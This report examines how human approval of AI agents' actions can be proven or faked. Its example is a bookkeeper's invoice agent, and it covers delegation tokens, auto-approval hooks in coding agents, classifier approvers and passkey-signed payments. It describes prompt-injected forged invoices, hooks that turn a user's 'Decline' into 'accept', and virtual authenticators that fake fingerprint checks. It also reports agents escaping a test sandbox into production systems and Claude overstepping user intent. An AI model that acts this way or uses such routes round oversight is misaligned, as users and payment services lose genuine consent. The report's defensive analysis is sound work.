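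- a header with a session identifier and an expiry time, 24 hours later by default;
- a principal, meaning the person who gave the authorisation, here Marta;
- a scope, which states her intent in ordinary language and can list permitted tools and a maximum number of hops;
- an empty chain.

Let T be all of this and k the issuer's private key. The issuer computes a root signature

s₀ = Sign(k, T)

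and attaches it. When the orchestrating agent delegates the invoice, the token gains a record r₁ with the agent's identifier, the time and a short summary of the action. The purchasing agent's step adds r₂. The signature on the nth record is

sₙ = Sign(k, [s₀, (r₁, s₁), …, (rₙ₋₁, sₙ₋₁), rₙ])

Each signature covers the root signature and all earlier records with their signatures. If the purchasing agent alters r₁, s₁ and s₂ no longer match.

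The payment agent checks the version, the expiry time, the root signature, the numbering of the records, each record's signature, the hop limit and the session. These checks require the issuer's public key, the session identifier and a clock, but no network connection. According to Dalugoda, checking a ten-hop chain takes under two milliseconds.

Verification detects the removal of a record only if a later record remains, though Dalugoda lists removal among the detectable changes. No signature covers r₂'s position as the last record, so if someone removes r₂, the shorter token still passes all seven checks. The payment agent could detect this by comparing the last remaining record with the agent that called it, but that comparison is not one of the seven checks.

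A larger limitation is that the issuer's key signs every record in version 0.1. As Dalugoda acknowledges, a signature on r₂ therefore shows that the issuer recorded the purchasing agent's step, but not that the agent took it. Separate keys for agents are planned for the next version.

They would not fix the root, which matters most for Marta. The issuer puts her name in the token, and the identifier can be any string the application chooses. A credential showing that a human is involved is optional. If the platform that runs the agents also holds the issuer's key, it can create a token in Marta's name without her involvement. In the worst case that Breckenridge and colleagues assume, where the agent controls the platform, HDP gives no evidence that a human was involved.

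If Marta changes her mind at noon, the payment agent may still accept the token until it expires, because HDP works offline and has no register to consult. The competing Intent Provenance Protocol requires agents to check a central register before each action. According to Dalugoda, it also ties every token to a key belonging to the specification's author, which HDP avoids.

### The intent gap

Suppose the issuer is honest, Marta authorised the work, and every signature is valid. Her instruction was "Settle this month's supplier invoices". That afternoon, a forged invoice arrives with Supplier A's letterhead and a criminal's bank account. The purchasing agent accepts it, adds an accurate record of what it is doing and requests the payment. The chain shows that Marta delegated the authority to pay invoices, but it leaves an intent gap because it doesn't show that she intended this payment,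 which she hadn't heard of when she gave the instruction.

HDP makes some attacks easier to find afterwards. An agent that acts without adding a record leaves a gap in the chain, and an outsider can't forge a record without the issuer's key. But Dalugoda concedes that the protocol can't detect when a legitimate agent has been tricked into adding a genuine record with a misleading summary. HDP stores the stated intent and leaves other software to judge whether an action fits it.

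Agents can also break into systems without a criminal directing them. AGNTCY recounts an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents had the legitimate goal of solving a benchmark. They escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for anything that would help. A signed record of the original goal would have remained valid throughout.

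Surapani and colleagues distinguish the path that authority takes from the path that information takes. Marta's authority reaches the purchasing agent through the orchestrating agent, while the bank account reaches it through an invoice from a stranger. A delegation chain records only the first path. In their view, the decision to allow an action must depend on both paths, including whether the content that prompted the action should have any influence over it.

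More precise permissions would narrow the gap. AGNTCY proposes that a client name the operation it wants in a structured field, because A2A requests currently describe the work only in free-form content. The purchasing agent could declare "pay Supplier A", and the payment agent could refuse anything beyond that. The declaration may only reduce the caller's existing permissions. But it comes from the purchasing agent, so it describes what the agent plans to do rather than what Marta wants.

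AGNTCY also sketches an authorisation object that names the person, the agents acting for her, the task, the action and the resource. If Marta approved an object that specified 4,800 euros, Supplier A and the account number, most of the gap would close, though she could still fail to notice that the account was wrong. AGNTCY argues that she should see both her original goal and the specific action, since neither is enough to judge by alone. But a server can check only the action, because the goal is written in prose.

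AGNTCY's identity service does not issue this object yet, but it can already hold a tool call, notify a registered device and wait for a person to decide. The notification shows the calling agent, the agent or service it is calling, and the tool. As AGNTCY describes it, the notification does not include the amount or payee, and the connection to A2A's paused tasks still has to be built.

Closing the gap entirely would mean asking Marta about every payment, which would defeat much of the purpose of delegating. Companies accept the same gap when they let an employee sign for purchases. A payment company may reasonably accept it too, provided it records the chain as a standing instruction.

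### Questions that only a human may answer

The core A2A specification has no field that reserves a question for a human. An extension could add one, and an agent could mark the extension as required and return an error to any client that does not declare support for it. But a client could declare support, accept a "human only" label, and still let a model answer and report that a human did.

The extension from DSR Corporation requires stronger evidence. When the payment agent needs authorisation, it requests a verifiable credential, a signed statement from a third party such as a government or an employer. The client can forward the request to the wallet app on Marta's phone, where she approves it. The wallet's signed response includes a challenge from the request. However, the design also lets the client agent control its own wallet. To be sure that a person approved, the payment agent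 would have to require a credential that only a person's wallet can hold, and the extension does not make it do so. In May, the protocol's own repository listed the extension as experimental (a2aproject, *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension*, 2026).

Other proposals sign the person's input, and it matters who holds the signing key. In Ushur's *H2A Profile*, a draft extension, an "edge agent" captures the input and signs it. The signature protects Marta's words after that point, but the edge agent could have invented them. Twilio's Agent-to-Human protocol instead puts the question to the person through a gateway. As AltexSoft's *Agent-to-Human (A2H) Protocol Explained* describes it, the gateway reaches her by text message, email, WhatsApp or phone and returns a signed response. The protocol also distinguishes collecting information from requesting authorisation, which A2A's free-text replies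 do not. However, if Marta's agent can read and send her email, it could answer an emailed question itself.

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposed a signed object that a human uses to confirm an agent's action before it happens. A2A or the Model Context Protocol could carry this object. The proposal would also let people give information to a tool without revealing it to the agent. The draft has since expired.

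*An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026) addresses the labelling problem most directly. This individual draft from August, which describes itself as intentionally incomplete, records both the participant responsible for each response and the actor that sent it. The payment agent's records could then name Marta as the participant and the purchasing agent as the actor, instead of calling both "user". The receiver also checks whether the participant is human in a trusted registry and ignores what the caller claims. The registry can establish that Marta is a person and that her account is active, but it cannot record whether she read the question before the purchasing agent answered for her.

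## Coding agents that answer for their users

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write software and run commands for a person. They can also act as Model Context Protocol clients, so they receive a server's question before any person does. Suppose Marta runs her invoice agent in one of them.

The program can stop for Marta's approval at two points. Before it calls the payment server's tool, it may ask her whether the agent may make that call. The server has no information about this permission prompt, because nothing has reached it yet. Once the call arrives, the server may send its own question, "Pay 4,800 euros to Supplier A?" Software can answer either question in Marta's place. If it answers the permission prompt, the server may treat the call as checked by a person when it was not. If it answers the server's question, the server receives a reply that looks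 like hers.

### Hooks in Claude Code

A hook is a small program that Claude Code runs at a set moment. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* documents one called `Elicitation`, which runs when a server requests input. Claude Code would normally show a dialog at this point. The hook receives the server's name, its message and the form, and it can answer, decline, cancel or leave the question to the user. To accept the payment for Marta, it would print this:

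```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "Elicitation",
    "action": "accept",
    "content": { "confirm": true }
  }
}
```

Claude Code then sends the action and content to the server without showing a dialog. The server receives exactly what it would have received if Marta had clicked. The outer label, which shows that a hook answered, stays on her computer.

In Anthropic's own, harmless example, an issue tracker repeatedly requests a project key, and a script fills in `DOCS`. The script first checks that the project key is the form's only field, and it leaves every other request to the dialog. A payment confirmation is harder to automate carefully. Marta's form has a single yes-or-no field, and the amount and payee appear only in the message. A script that accepts everything under 5,000 euros would have to find the amount in the server's message, whose wording could change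 at any time.

A second hook, `ElicitationResult`, runs after the user responds and before the reply is sent. It can replace the user's values, such as by turning `alice` into a full email address. It also runs when the user declines, and its action replaces theirs. Anthropic warns that a hook that doesn't check whether the user declined can turn a refusal into an acceptance, so Marta could click "Decline" and still have "accept" sent in her name.

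In URL mode, a hook that returns "accept" also prevents the web page from opening. If a server treated that "accept" as approval of the payment, it would pay without anyone having seen the question.

The hooks for these two events can be scripts, web endpoints or tools on a connected server. Claude Code also has hooks that send a question to a language model, but it doesn't offer them for these events. A script or web endpoint can still call a model itself.

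Marta can set up a hook in her own settings, but she may also get one from somebody else. A project's settings file can contain hooks and be shared with the project's code, plugins can include their own hooks, and an organisation can impose hooks on everyone. An automated "accept" may therefore come from a rule that Jonas wrote and Marta downloaded with the project. Administrators can limit this with a setting that blocks most hooks they have not approved.

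### Codex and its reviewer

By default, Codex's agent has no network access and can typically touch only the current project folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An approval policy determines when it must ask before acting.

With Auto-review switched on, those requests go to a second agent. OpenAI says it handles requests such as commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests and some calls to Model Context Protocol tools. The reviewer decides whether the action should run and explains why. If it refuses, Codex tells the main agent to find a safer way or to stop and ask the user. OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it leaves the limits in place and changes only who decides on requests to exceed them.

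Users can write the reviewer's policy in ordinary language in their configuration file. A company can also set its own policy, which takes precedence over the user's, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. So Marta may choose automatic review while her employer determines what the reviewer approves.

The settings also cover questions from servers. *Codex CLI Guardian Approval* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's guide from April, lists a category for them called `mcp_elicitations`. If the user sets it to false, Codex rejects these requests without showing them to the user. Otherwise the automatic reviewer, called the guardian in the guide, can decide them. The agent's requests for additional permissions always go to the user, so the reviewer can't expand the agent's permissions. Codex gained these abilities gradually. A code change by the contributor charley-oai still listed automatic review of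 elicitations from delegated agents as out of scope.

The server may also mistake a silent rejection for the user's own refusal. For a payment, though, a false refusal does much less harm than a false approval.

### Copilot's autopilot

Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, distinguishes between skipping permission prompts and answering questions automatically. With the Bypass Approvals setting, the agent runs every tool without asking but still waits for a person if it has a question that requires a decision, according to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*. With Autopilot, the agent also answers such questions itself and continues until it judges the task complete.

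Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* also describes a middle setting in the editor, "Assisted permissions", in which a language model assesses each tool call and refers the ones it doesn't approve to the user. The user picks the setting for each session, and an organisation can disable settings it doesn't want. Under the manual setting, the user can also switch off automatic approval for a tool as sensitive as Marta's.

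Autopilot answers questions on the user's behalf, and users have asked for this. One user of Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, complained that the program still stopped for elicitation prompts in autopilot mode, which "defeats the purpose". The user gave the example of `ask_user`, the tool the agent uses to ask the person questions. The user proposed selecting the first option automatically, because the model usually lists its recommendation first, and letting the model write answers to free-text questions. Logging the chosen answers would be optional.

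The program now answers questions that its own agent wrote. Version 0.0.422, released on 5 March 2026, displays "Making best guess on autopilot" when it responds to `ask_user` by itself. This doesn't establish whether the program also answers questions from an outside server.

The reasoning behind the proposal fails when a server, rather than the agent, writes the question. If the payment server offers "today" and "at the end of the month", the server's developers chose the order, and nobody on Marta's side recommended the first option. Even when the agent writes the question, picking the recommended option means that the agent follows its own recommendation. The program at least tells the user that it is guessing, but a server that received the guess as an ordinary "accept" would get no such notice.

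### Handlers written by developers

Companies that build their own clients don't need hooks, because they can register a function that answers requests, as with the Python library and AG2's `hitl_hook`. GitHub's development kit for Copilot also lets a connected program respond to pending elicitation requests. In these cases the developer decides how to answer, and the user may have no setting to inspect.

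| Mechanism | Who sets it up | What decides | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `Elicitation` hook | User, project, plugin or organisation | A script, web endpoint or tool | An ordinary reply |
| Claude Code, `ElicitationResult` hook | The same | A person, whose reply the hook may then change | An ordinary reply |
| Claude Code, auto mode | On by default on many plans; user or organisation can change it | Fixed rules, then a model | The tool call |
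| Codex, Auto-review | User or organisation | A second agent | The tool call, or a reply to its question |
| Visual Studio Code, Assisted permissions | User, within the organisation's limits | A model, then a person if the model doesn't approve | The tool call |
| Registered handler | Developer of the client | Whatever the function contains | An ordinary reply |

None of these mechanisms has a standard way to tell the server that software gave the answer or approved the call.

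### Why people automate their answers

In some runs, the agent has nobody to ask. Claude Code's headless mode has no user interface, so a person can't respond to a prompt. Other runs start with a person at the keyboard and continue after that person leaves. One Copilot user wanted to switch to autopilot before going to sleep so that a question wouldn't hold up the agent all night.

People who do stay at the keyboard get tired of the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. OpenAI gives similar reasons for building its reviewer and adds that users often approve commands without fully understanding the consequences.

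Many users have responded by writing rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created such a rule. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python at another 43%. The second kind is nearly as broad, since a Python program can do almost anything. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff also allowed every command beginning with "python".

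Both companies built their automated approvers partly as an alternative to such rules. They also sell products that become more useful when people interrupt them less. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes, but people who adopt the feature may differ from those who don't.

### A written rule and a model's judgement

Suppose Marta writes a rule that accepts payments under 5,000 euros to existing suppliers. She or an auditor can read it later and know what it will do. If the payment company learns of the rule, it can decide whether to honour it.

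The rule's weakness is that it checks only what she thought of, so a forged invoice in Supplier A's name could satisfy it.

A model might detect the unfamiliar account. But Marta made no decision about this case, even in advance, so the model has to infer what she would have wanted, and she can't fully predict its answer. A policy written in ordinary language, as in Codex, falls between the two, because she writes the policy and the model interprets it.

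Claude Code's auto mode combines both methods. As described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, each action passes through up to three tiers:

1. Built-in lists and the user's own rules allow harmless tools and specific permitted commands. Auto mode ignores the very broad rules, such as those for all Python commands.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without a check, because version control lets the user review them later.
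3. A model, called the classifier, judges everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside tools.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision to allow or block, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, a second stage reviews the same material with more reasoning and makes the final decision. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In headless mode, it ends the run instead.

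Anthropic lets the classifier see only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the documents and search results the agent has read because they may contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier performed worse when this material was included. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) similarly found in *Approve What, Exactly?* that models acting as approvers judged far better from a trusted description of the action than from the agent's own description.

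This protection has a drawback in Marta's case. The classifier would receive her instruction to settle the month's invoices and a call that pays 4,800 euros to an account. It would not receive the invoice, so it couldn't compare the account with the one on file or detect a forgery. It might block the payment because Marta never named the account, but she didn't name the accounts on the genuine invoices either, so the same rule would block those payments too.

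Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. It took an instruction about the task as approval of a particular step. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Delegation makes this harder, as it does under Agent2Agent. When one agent assigns work to a subagent, the subagent sees the assignment as a message from the user, so everything in it looks authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier before the handover, while it can still compare the assignment with what the user said. It checks again when the subagent returns its results.

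### How carefully people review

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. The figure was 93% in Anthropic's earlier article on the design of auto mode.

An approval rate alone can't show whether people are careless. If 97% of the requests are harmless, an attentive reviewer would approve 97% of them. A more informative figure from Anthropic is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Plans are a chance for people to express preferences, so more disagreement is natural, but the figure suggests that users still read some of what they're shown.

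To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked in a test environment and knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

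Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing of the commands at random. If it didn't, the later group may contain more people who click quickly, and part of the drop would be due to that difference rather than fatigue.

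The study has other limits. The code wasn't the testers' own, they would not have to repair any damage, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Marta, who has to explain a missing 4,800 euros to her employer, might look more closely than they did. The prompts also showed computer commands, which take more expertise to judge than an amount and a payee. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome and published the study to support making auto mode the default.

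Even allowing generously for all this, the result weakens an assumption behind many requests for approval, that a person who clicks "accept" would have noticed a problem. Proof of the click would show the payment server only that a person had the chance to object.

### How well automated approvers do

An automated approver can block a harmless action, which wastes time, or allow a dangerous one. Before releasing auto mode, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic then tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it allowed 17% of them.

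Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine cases. With a sample this small, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6%, but it also blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions.

Results vary a great deal with the test:

| Test of auto mode | Size | Dangerous actions allowed |
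|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which Claude overstepped | 52 actions | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 actions | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 commands | 11% (testers: 86.4%) |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not stated | 7% |
| Ambiguous system administration tasks | 128 scenarios | 81% |

The last row comes from an outside test reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test's scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, which makes them harder to judge than the plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Many of the risky actions also never reached the classifier, because the agent took them by editing files inside the project folder. Even if the classifier is accurate on the actions it checks, it may therefore leave a user exposed to the ones that bypass it.

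Attacks by outsiders are a separate danger. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the approver can account for little of that, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off. The effect was larger in Codex. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% when Auto-review was on. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the second figure may be out of date.

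Data from real use also favours auto mode, though less decisively. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

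Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have stopped only slightly more dangerous commands than auto mode alone, according to a rough estimate from the paid-tester study. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for auto mode alone. A second reviewer adds little if that reviewer approves nearly everything. A person who saw only the few requests that the model found doubtful might do much better, since fatigue would have less time to set in, but the study didn't test this.

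Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its earlier article calls auto mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully. The study measured how people typically behave when prompts keep appearing, so it doesn't contradict either point.

Whether a person or a model is the better approver depends on why the payment company wants approval. A good model may be better than a tired bookkeeper at catching a wrong account number, but if the company wants Marta's agreement, a model can't supply it, however accurate it is.

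### The records that remain

Some of these programs do record that software answered. If Marta starts Claude Code in debug mode, it logs "Elicitation resolved by hook" and the answer. Codex's reviewer returns its rationale along with its decision. An honest user can check these records to find out what happened.

The payment company can't rely on them in the same way. The debug log is on Marta's computer, where she or software with access to her files could change it, and the protocol doesn't send it to the server. The problem extends beyond this product. Kodathala and colleagues reviewed ten agent runtimes (the software that runs agents and their tools) and found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify.

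## Passkeys: a signature on the approved action

To hold Marta to a payment, the company needs evidence that can't come from software on her computer acting without her. A passkey can supply part of that evidence. It is a private key that a phone, laptop or security key keeps for one website and is meant to use only after a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN. People mostly use a passkey's signature to log in, but it can also cover a payment. W3C made the third version of the underlying standard, WebAuthn, an official recommendation on 25 August 2026 and published a first draft of the fourth three weeks later.

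### How a passkey signs

Marta first has to enrol her passkey. She logs in to the payment site another way, such as with a password, and the site sends a random challenge. Her phone checks her fingerprint and creates a new key pair for that site. It keeps the private key k and returns the public key K, which the site stores with her account. The phone may include an attestation with K.

From then on, the site can request a signature by sending a new challenge to the page in Marta's browser. The browser then writes a short text called the client data, which contains the challenge, the address of the requesting site, and a label that distinguishes a login from an enrolment. Because the browser fills in the address, a fraudulent copy of the payment site can't obtain a signature that the real site would accept.

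The browser then computes a hash of the client data and passes only that hash to the phone. After checking Marta's fingerprint, the phone adds its own part, the authenticator data. This takes up at least 37 bytes: 32 for a hash of the site's domain name, one for a set of yes-or-no flags, and four for a counter. If d is the client data, a the authenticator data and H the hash function, the signature is

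σ = Sign(k, a ‖ H(d))

where ‖ means that one string follows the other. The site receives a, d and σ, verifies the signature with K, and checks what it covers:

| Signed item | Who supplies it | What the site checks |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request | Browser | It is a login, not an enrolment |
| Challenge | Site, through the browser | It is the one the site just issued |
| Site address | Browser | It is the site's own address |
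| Hash of the domain name | Phone | It matches the site's domain |
| User presence flag | Phone | It is on |
| User verification flag | Phone | It is on, if the site required verification |
| Backup flags | Phone | They fit the enrolment record and the site's policy |
| Counter | Phone | It has gone up, if the device uses one |

A site that relies on the phone checking a fingerprint or PIN has to require that check. Under the default setting, the phone does the check if it can, but the site ignores the flag that shows whether it did. A payment server that kept the default would accept a touch from Jonas even if the phone hadn't checked his fingerprint or PIN.

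W3C also warns sites not to rely on the verification flag the first time a security key reports it. If the key previously reported only touches, someone other than its owner may have just set its PIN, so the site should first ask for another proof of identity.

The counter helps detect copied keys, because if two copies are both in use, one will eventually send a number the site has already seen. But a repeated number is only a warning sign, and some devices always send zero.

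### From a login to an approval

For an ordinary login, the challenge is a random number. If Marta logs in and her agent then requests a payment, the company has evidence that she logged in but not that she approved the 4,800 euros. The server can fix this by computing the challenge from the payment details. Browsers and phones treat all challenges alike, so they need no changes.

The server first writes the payment in a fixed form:

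```json
{"action":"pay","amount_cents":480000,"currency":"EUR","invoice":"1107","payee":"Supplier A"}
```

A real server would add the account number, since the name alone wouldn't rule out a criminal's account. The data has to be written in a fixed form because "4,800" and "4800.00" mean the same to Marta but give different hashes. An internet standard for JSON, the data format used here, specifies details such as the order of the fields and how to write numbers. Kodathala and colleagues describe a Microsoft design that writes decimal numbers in the style of one programming language. Software in another language would compute a different hash for three of their five sample numbers. Such a mismatch blocks a valid approval but doesn't let a false one through, and writing amounts in whole cents avoids it.

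If A is the text above, the approval goes as follows:

1. The server computes h = H(A).
2. It generates a random number n and an identifier i for this approval, and stores both with A.
3. It computes the challenge c = H(h, i, n).
4. Its web page shows Marta the payment and passes c to her browser, which writes c into the client data d.
5. Marta gives her fingerprint, and her phone returns σ = Sign(k, a ‖ H(d)).
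6. The server computes c again from the stored A, i and n, and checks that d contains it. It makes the other checks, verifies σ with K, and carries out the payment in A.

W3C requires random challenges, and without n and i, two payments with identical details would share one.

Suppose the client changes 4,800 euros to 48,000 after Marta has approved. The altered text A′ has a different hash, so its challenge would be c′. If the client leaves d unchanged, the server finds c instead of c′ and refuses the payment. If the client writes c′ into d, then H(d) changes and σ no longer verifies. To get a valid signature over the new amount, the client would need the key in Marta's phone.

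The server can still lose this protection in step 6. Under the Model Context Protocol, the client sends the payment details again when it retries a call, and these could differ from the details the person approved. After verifying the signature, the server should use only the stored details to make the payment.

An elicitation reply has no field for such a signature, but a URL-mode page can request one. A logged-in browser alone can't supply the signature. The company can also keep A, i, n, a, d and σ as an approval record that anyone with K can check.

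### A mandate for the agent and two flags

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes giving the agent its own key for routine actions so that Marta doesn't have to approve every invoice. She would use her passkey to set the limits and approve exceptions.

A separate program, the Agent Authenticator, keeps the agent's keys, so the agent never holds them. It uses a different key for each service, stores the keys in secure hardware where possible, and checks every request before signing. The software that runs the agent supplies the service's address from the live connection, as a browser does for a passkey. If a malicious invoice causes the model to contact a criminal's server, none of the agent's keys will work there.

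Marta sets the limits in a mandate (payment protocols have mandates of their own). For her invoices, it would state:

- which agent key it covers, identified by a hash of the public key;
- which Agent Authenticator holds the key, and how well its hardware must protect it;
- which services the agent may use, here the payment company;
- which actions it may take, such as paying existing suppliers up to 1,000 euros;
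- which actions need her fresh approval, such as larger payments;
- whether the agent may pass work to other agents;
- when the mandate expires.

The Agent Authenticator shows the user a plain-language draft of the mandate on her computer or phone. If she agrees, her passkey signs with the mandate's hash as the challenge. The service verifies her signature and stores the agent's public key with her account as a separate credential, which the service can revoke without locking her out.

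A mandate starts with a signature from the person's own passkey, whereas an issuer signs Dalugoda's delegation tokens. If the agent passes work to another agent, that agent's mandate must be narrower.

For each action, the Agent Authenticator signs a set of data called AgentData, which contains:

- the service's identifier and address;
- the service's challenge;
- the identifier of the agent's credential;
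- the hash of the mandate;
- the level of hardware protection;
- a counter that must always rise;
- the action itself;
- two flags, `mb` and `ha`.

These flags replace the presence and verification flags of an ordinary passkey. `mb` means the agent is acting within its mandate, and `ha` means a human approved this specific action. A payment of 480 euros to an existing supplier would need only `mb`. For a payment of 4,800 euros, the Agent Authenticator would send a summary to Marta's phone, and her passkey would sign a hash of the AgentData. The agent's message would then carry `ha` and her signature.

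A payment company could use this flag to tell a standing instruction from a fresh decision, which the core Agent2Agent protocol provides no way to do. The flag alone is only a claim by the Agent Authenticator, but the company can check it because it comes with Marta's signature, which is valid only for this AgentData.

Ganesan sets out the service's checks in order. The service confirms that:

1. the credential exists and nobody has revoked it;
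2. the identifier and address are its own;
3. the challenge is fresh and unused;
4. the agent's signature is valid;
5. the counter has risen;
6. the mandate matches the registered one and hasn't expired;
7. the mandate permits the action;
8. the hardware protection is strong enough;
9. a valid human approval is attached, if the action needs one.

If every check passes, the service issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key. It would also have to restrict the token to the approved payment, or the agent could use the token for a different payment before it expires.

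A passkey works only for the site that enrolled it, but one mandate can name several services. Ganesan doesn't specify which site's passkey signs such a mandate, or how the other services would get the public key to check the signature.

The Agent Authenticator also keeps a signed record of each action it authorises or refuses. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so changing a record later breaks the chain. Every message to a service carries the latest hash, so the service has its own evidence if someone later rewrites the chain.

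Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements or user tests. The security analysis is informal. Ganesan applies the design to five real incidents involving stolen or misused credentials and judges from incident reports that it would have blocked three and contained two. Ganesan also notes that on ordinary computers, the operating system usually can't prove which program requested a signature. Malicious software on Marta's laptop might therefore pose as her agent and make small payments under the mandate, though it couldn't forge her passkey's signature for a large one.

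### A working prototype

Kodathala and colleagues built a system, in about 5,600 lines of code, that hashes actions into passkey challenges. Their gateway, Agent Step-Up, stands between an agent and the services it calls. When an action needs approval, the gateway stores it and gives the agent only an identifier. Marta would open a page from the gateway on her phone, read a card describing the action and sign. The agent would then call again with the identifier, and the gateway would carry out the stored action once.

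The cryptography adds little delay. On a laptop, the gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey's signature, not counting network delays or the time a person needs to decide. In the tests, attempts to change or replay an approved action failed. But the tests used a software authenticator instead of a phone, and simulated people or language models made the decisions, so the results can't show how carefully a real bookkeeper would read the card.

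The researchers also analysed the design with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks. They proved that an action runs only if the human approved that same action, under three assumptions:

- The person decides from the gateway's description and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of the device can enrol the first passkey.
- The page shows the action that belongs to the challenge it passes on.

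When they removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. Without the third, for example, a page could show one action and obtain a valid signature for another.

### The authenticator doesn't show the payment

The third assumption is necessary because an authenticator signs the challenge without displaying it. In WebAuthn, it couldn't display the payment even with a large screen, because it receives only H(d), a hash from which it can't recover the amount or the payee.

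Marta's phone may show which site is requesting a signature and for which account. The web page or app shows the amount and payee. If the page shows 480 euros but its challenge is for a payment of 4,800 euros, every check still succeeds when she gives her fingerprint. The company can prove that her key signed for 4,800 euros, but not that she read that figure.

The W3C standard describes a signature as the authenticator's assertion that the user consented to a specific transaction, such as a login or a purchase, but none of the standard fields that the signature covers contains the text the user read. The format allows extensions, but the fourth version's section on authenticator extensions is empty so far.

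Several parties could show Marta a false amount. An agent that controls her browser may be able to alter the page. An attacker could place a misleading layer over a payment page embedded in another site. W3C warns that malicious code on the service's own pages could undo all of WebAuthn's guarantees. The company also writes the page itself, so in a dispute Marta could say that the page showed her 480 euros, and the signature wouldn't disprove that.

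Kodathala and colleagues propose that trusted software write the description directly from the stored action. Their card lists every recipient, shows invisible characters and flags shortened text. It puts the agent's explanation in a closed box marked as untrusted. A page that followed these rules would prevent the agent from describing 4,800 euros as 480, but Marta would still have to trust whoever runs the gateway.

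Another remedy is to ask for confirmation on a separate phone, because an agent on the person's laptop can't redraw the phone's screen. The researchers found no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer, but their simulated attackers never took control of that computer's display, which is when a second screen should matter most. Ganesan also sends approvals to the person's own device, and the summary again comes from software, the Agent Authenticator.

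Sending requests to a phone creates its own risk. W3C notes that people can be tricked into authorising malicious requests that someone else started remotely. For example, Marta might be logging in to the payment site when her agent triggers an approval, and mistake the second prompt for part of the login.

### What the service can learn about the key

How much a valid signature reveals about Marta depends on where the key is and how it got into her account.

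#### Synced passkeys

Many passkeys can be copied between devices, for example through a cloud account. The signed data includes a permanent flag showing whether a key may ever leave the device that created it, and a second flag showing whether a backup currently exists. The payment company can use these flags to refuse keys that aren't tied to one device.

The flags don't show how many copies of the passkey exist, which devices have them or who controls the cloud account. An attestation doesn't show this either, because it describes the device that created the key, and a different device may be signing now. If Marta's passkey syncs from her phone to the laptop where her agent runs, the phone is no longer the only place to approve a payment, and malicious software on the laptop could try to use the copy of the passkey there.

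For this reason, Ganesan recommends that approvers use passkeys tied to one device. But someone who loses the device loses the key. W3C advises sites to let users enrol several keys, though each additional key can also approve payments.

#### Software authenticators

According to W3C, a software authenticator may keep its keys on a server. The standard also defines virtual authenticators for testing websites, which use settings in place of a person's actions. The setting `isUserConsenting` is on by default, so every presence test succeeds. A single command turns on `isUserVerified`, which makes every fingerprint or PIN check succeed too. The resulting signature carries the flags for both presence and verification without anyone having done anything to confirm.

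An agent that drives a browser through its testing interface could set up a virtual authenticator. It still couldn't sign with the passkey in Marta's phone, but it could enrol a new key in her account. If it got hold of an exported copy of an existing key, it could use that too, because another test command loads a private key into the virtual authenticator.

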